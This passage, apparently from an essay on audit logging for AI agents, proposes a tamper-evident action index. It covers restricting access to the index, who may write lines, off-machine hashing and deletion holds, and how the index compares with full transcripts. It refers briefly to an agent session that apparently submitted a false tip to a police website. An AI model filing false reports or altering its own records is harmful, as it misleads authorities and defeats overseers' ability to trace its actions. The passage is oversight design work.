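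An index lists a company's servers and scheduled jobs, which would help an intruder, and it names the people who made requests. The company would need to restrict access to it and remove secrets from the request line. The harness would write new lines, the agent could read its user's lines but not change them, and a separate machine would hold the latest hash.

The index also can't replace a transcript for explaining why an agent acted as it did. If someone finds a serious problem within the first 30 days, they can suspend deletion for that session. Otherwise, only the index remains. That might have been enough for the false tip, because a single line recording that a session had submitted a form to the police website at 11:27 p.m. on July 18 would have matched the police's own record, even if Anthropic had deleted the transcript in August.
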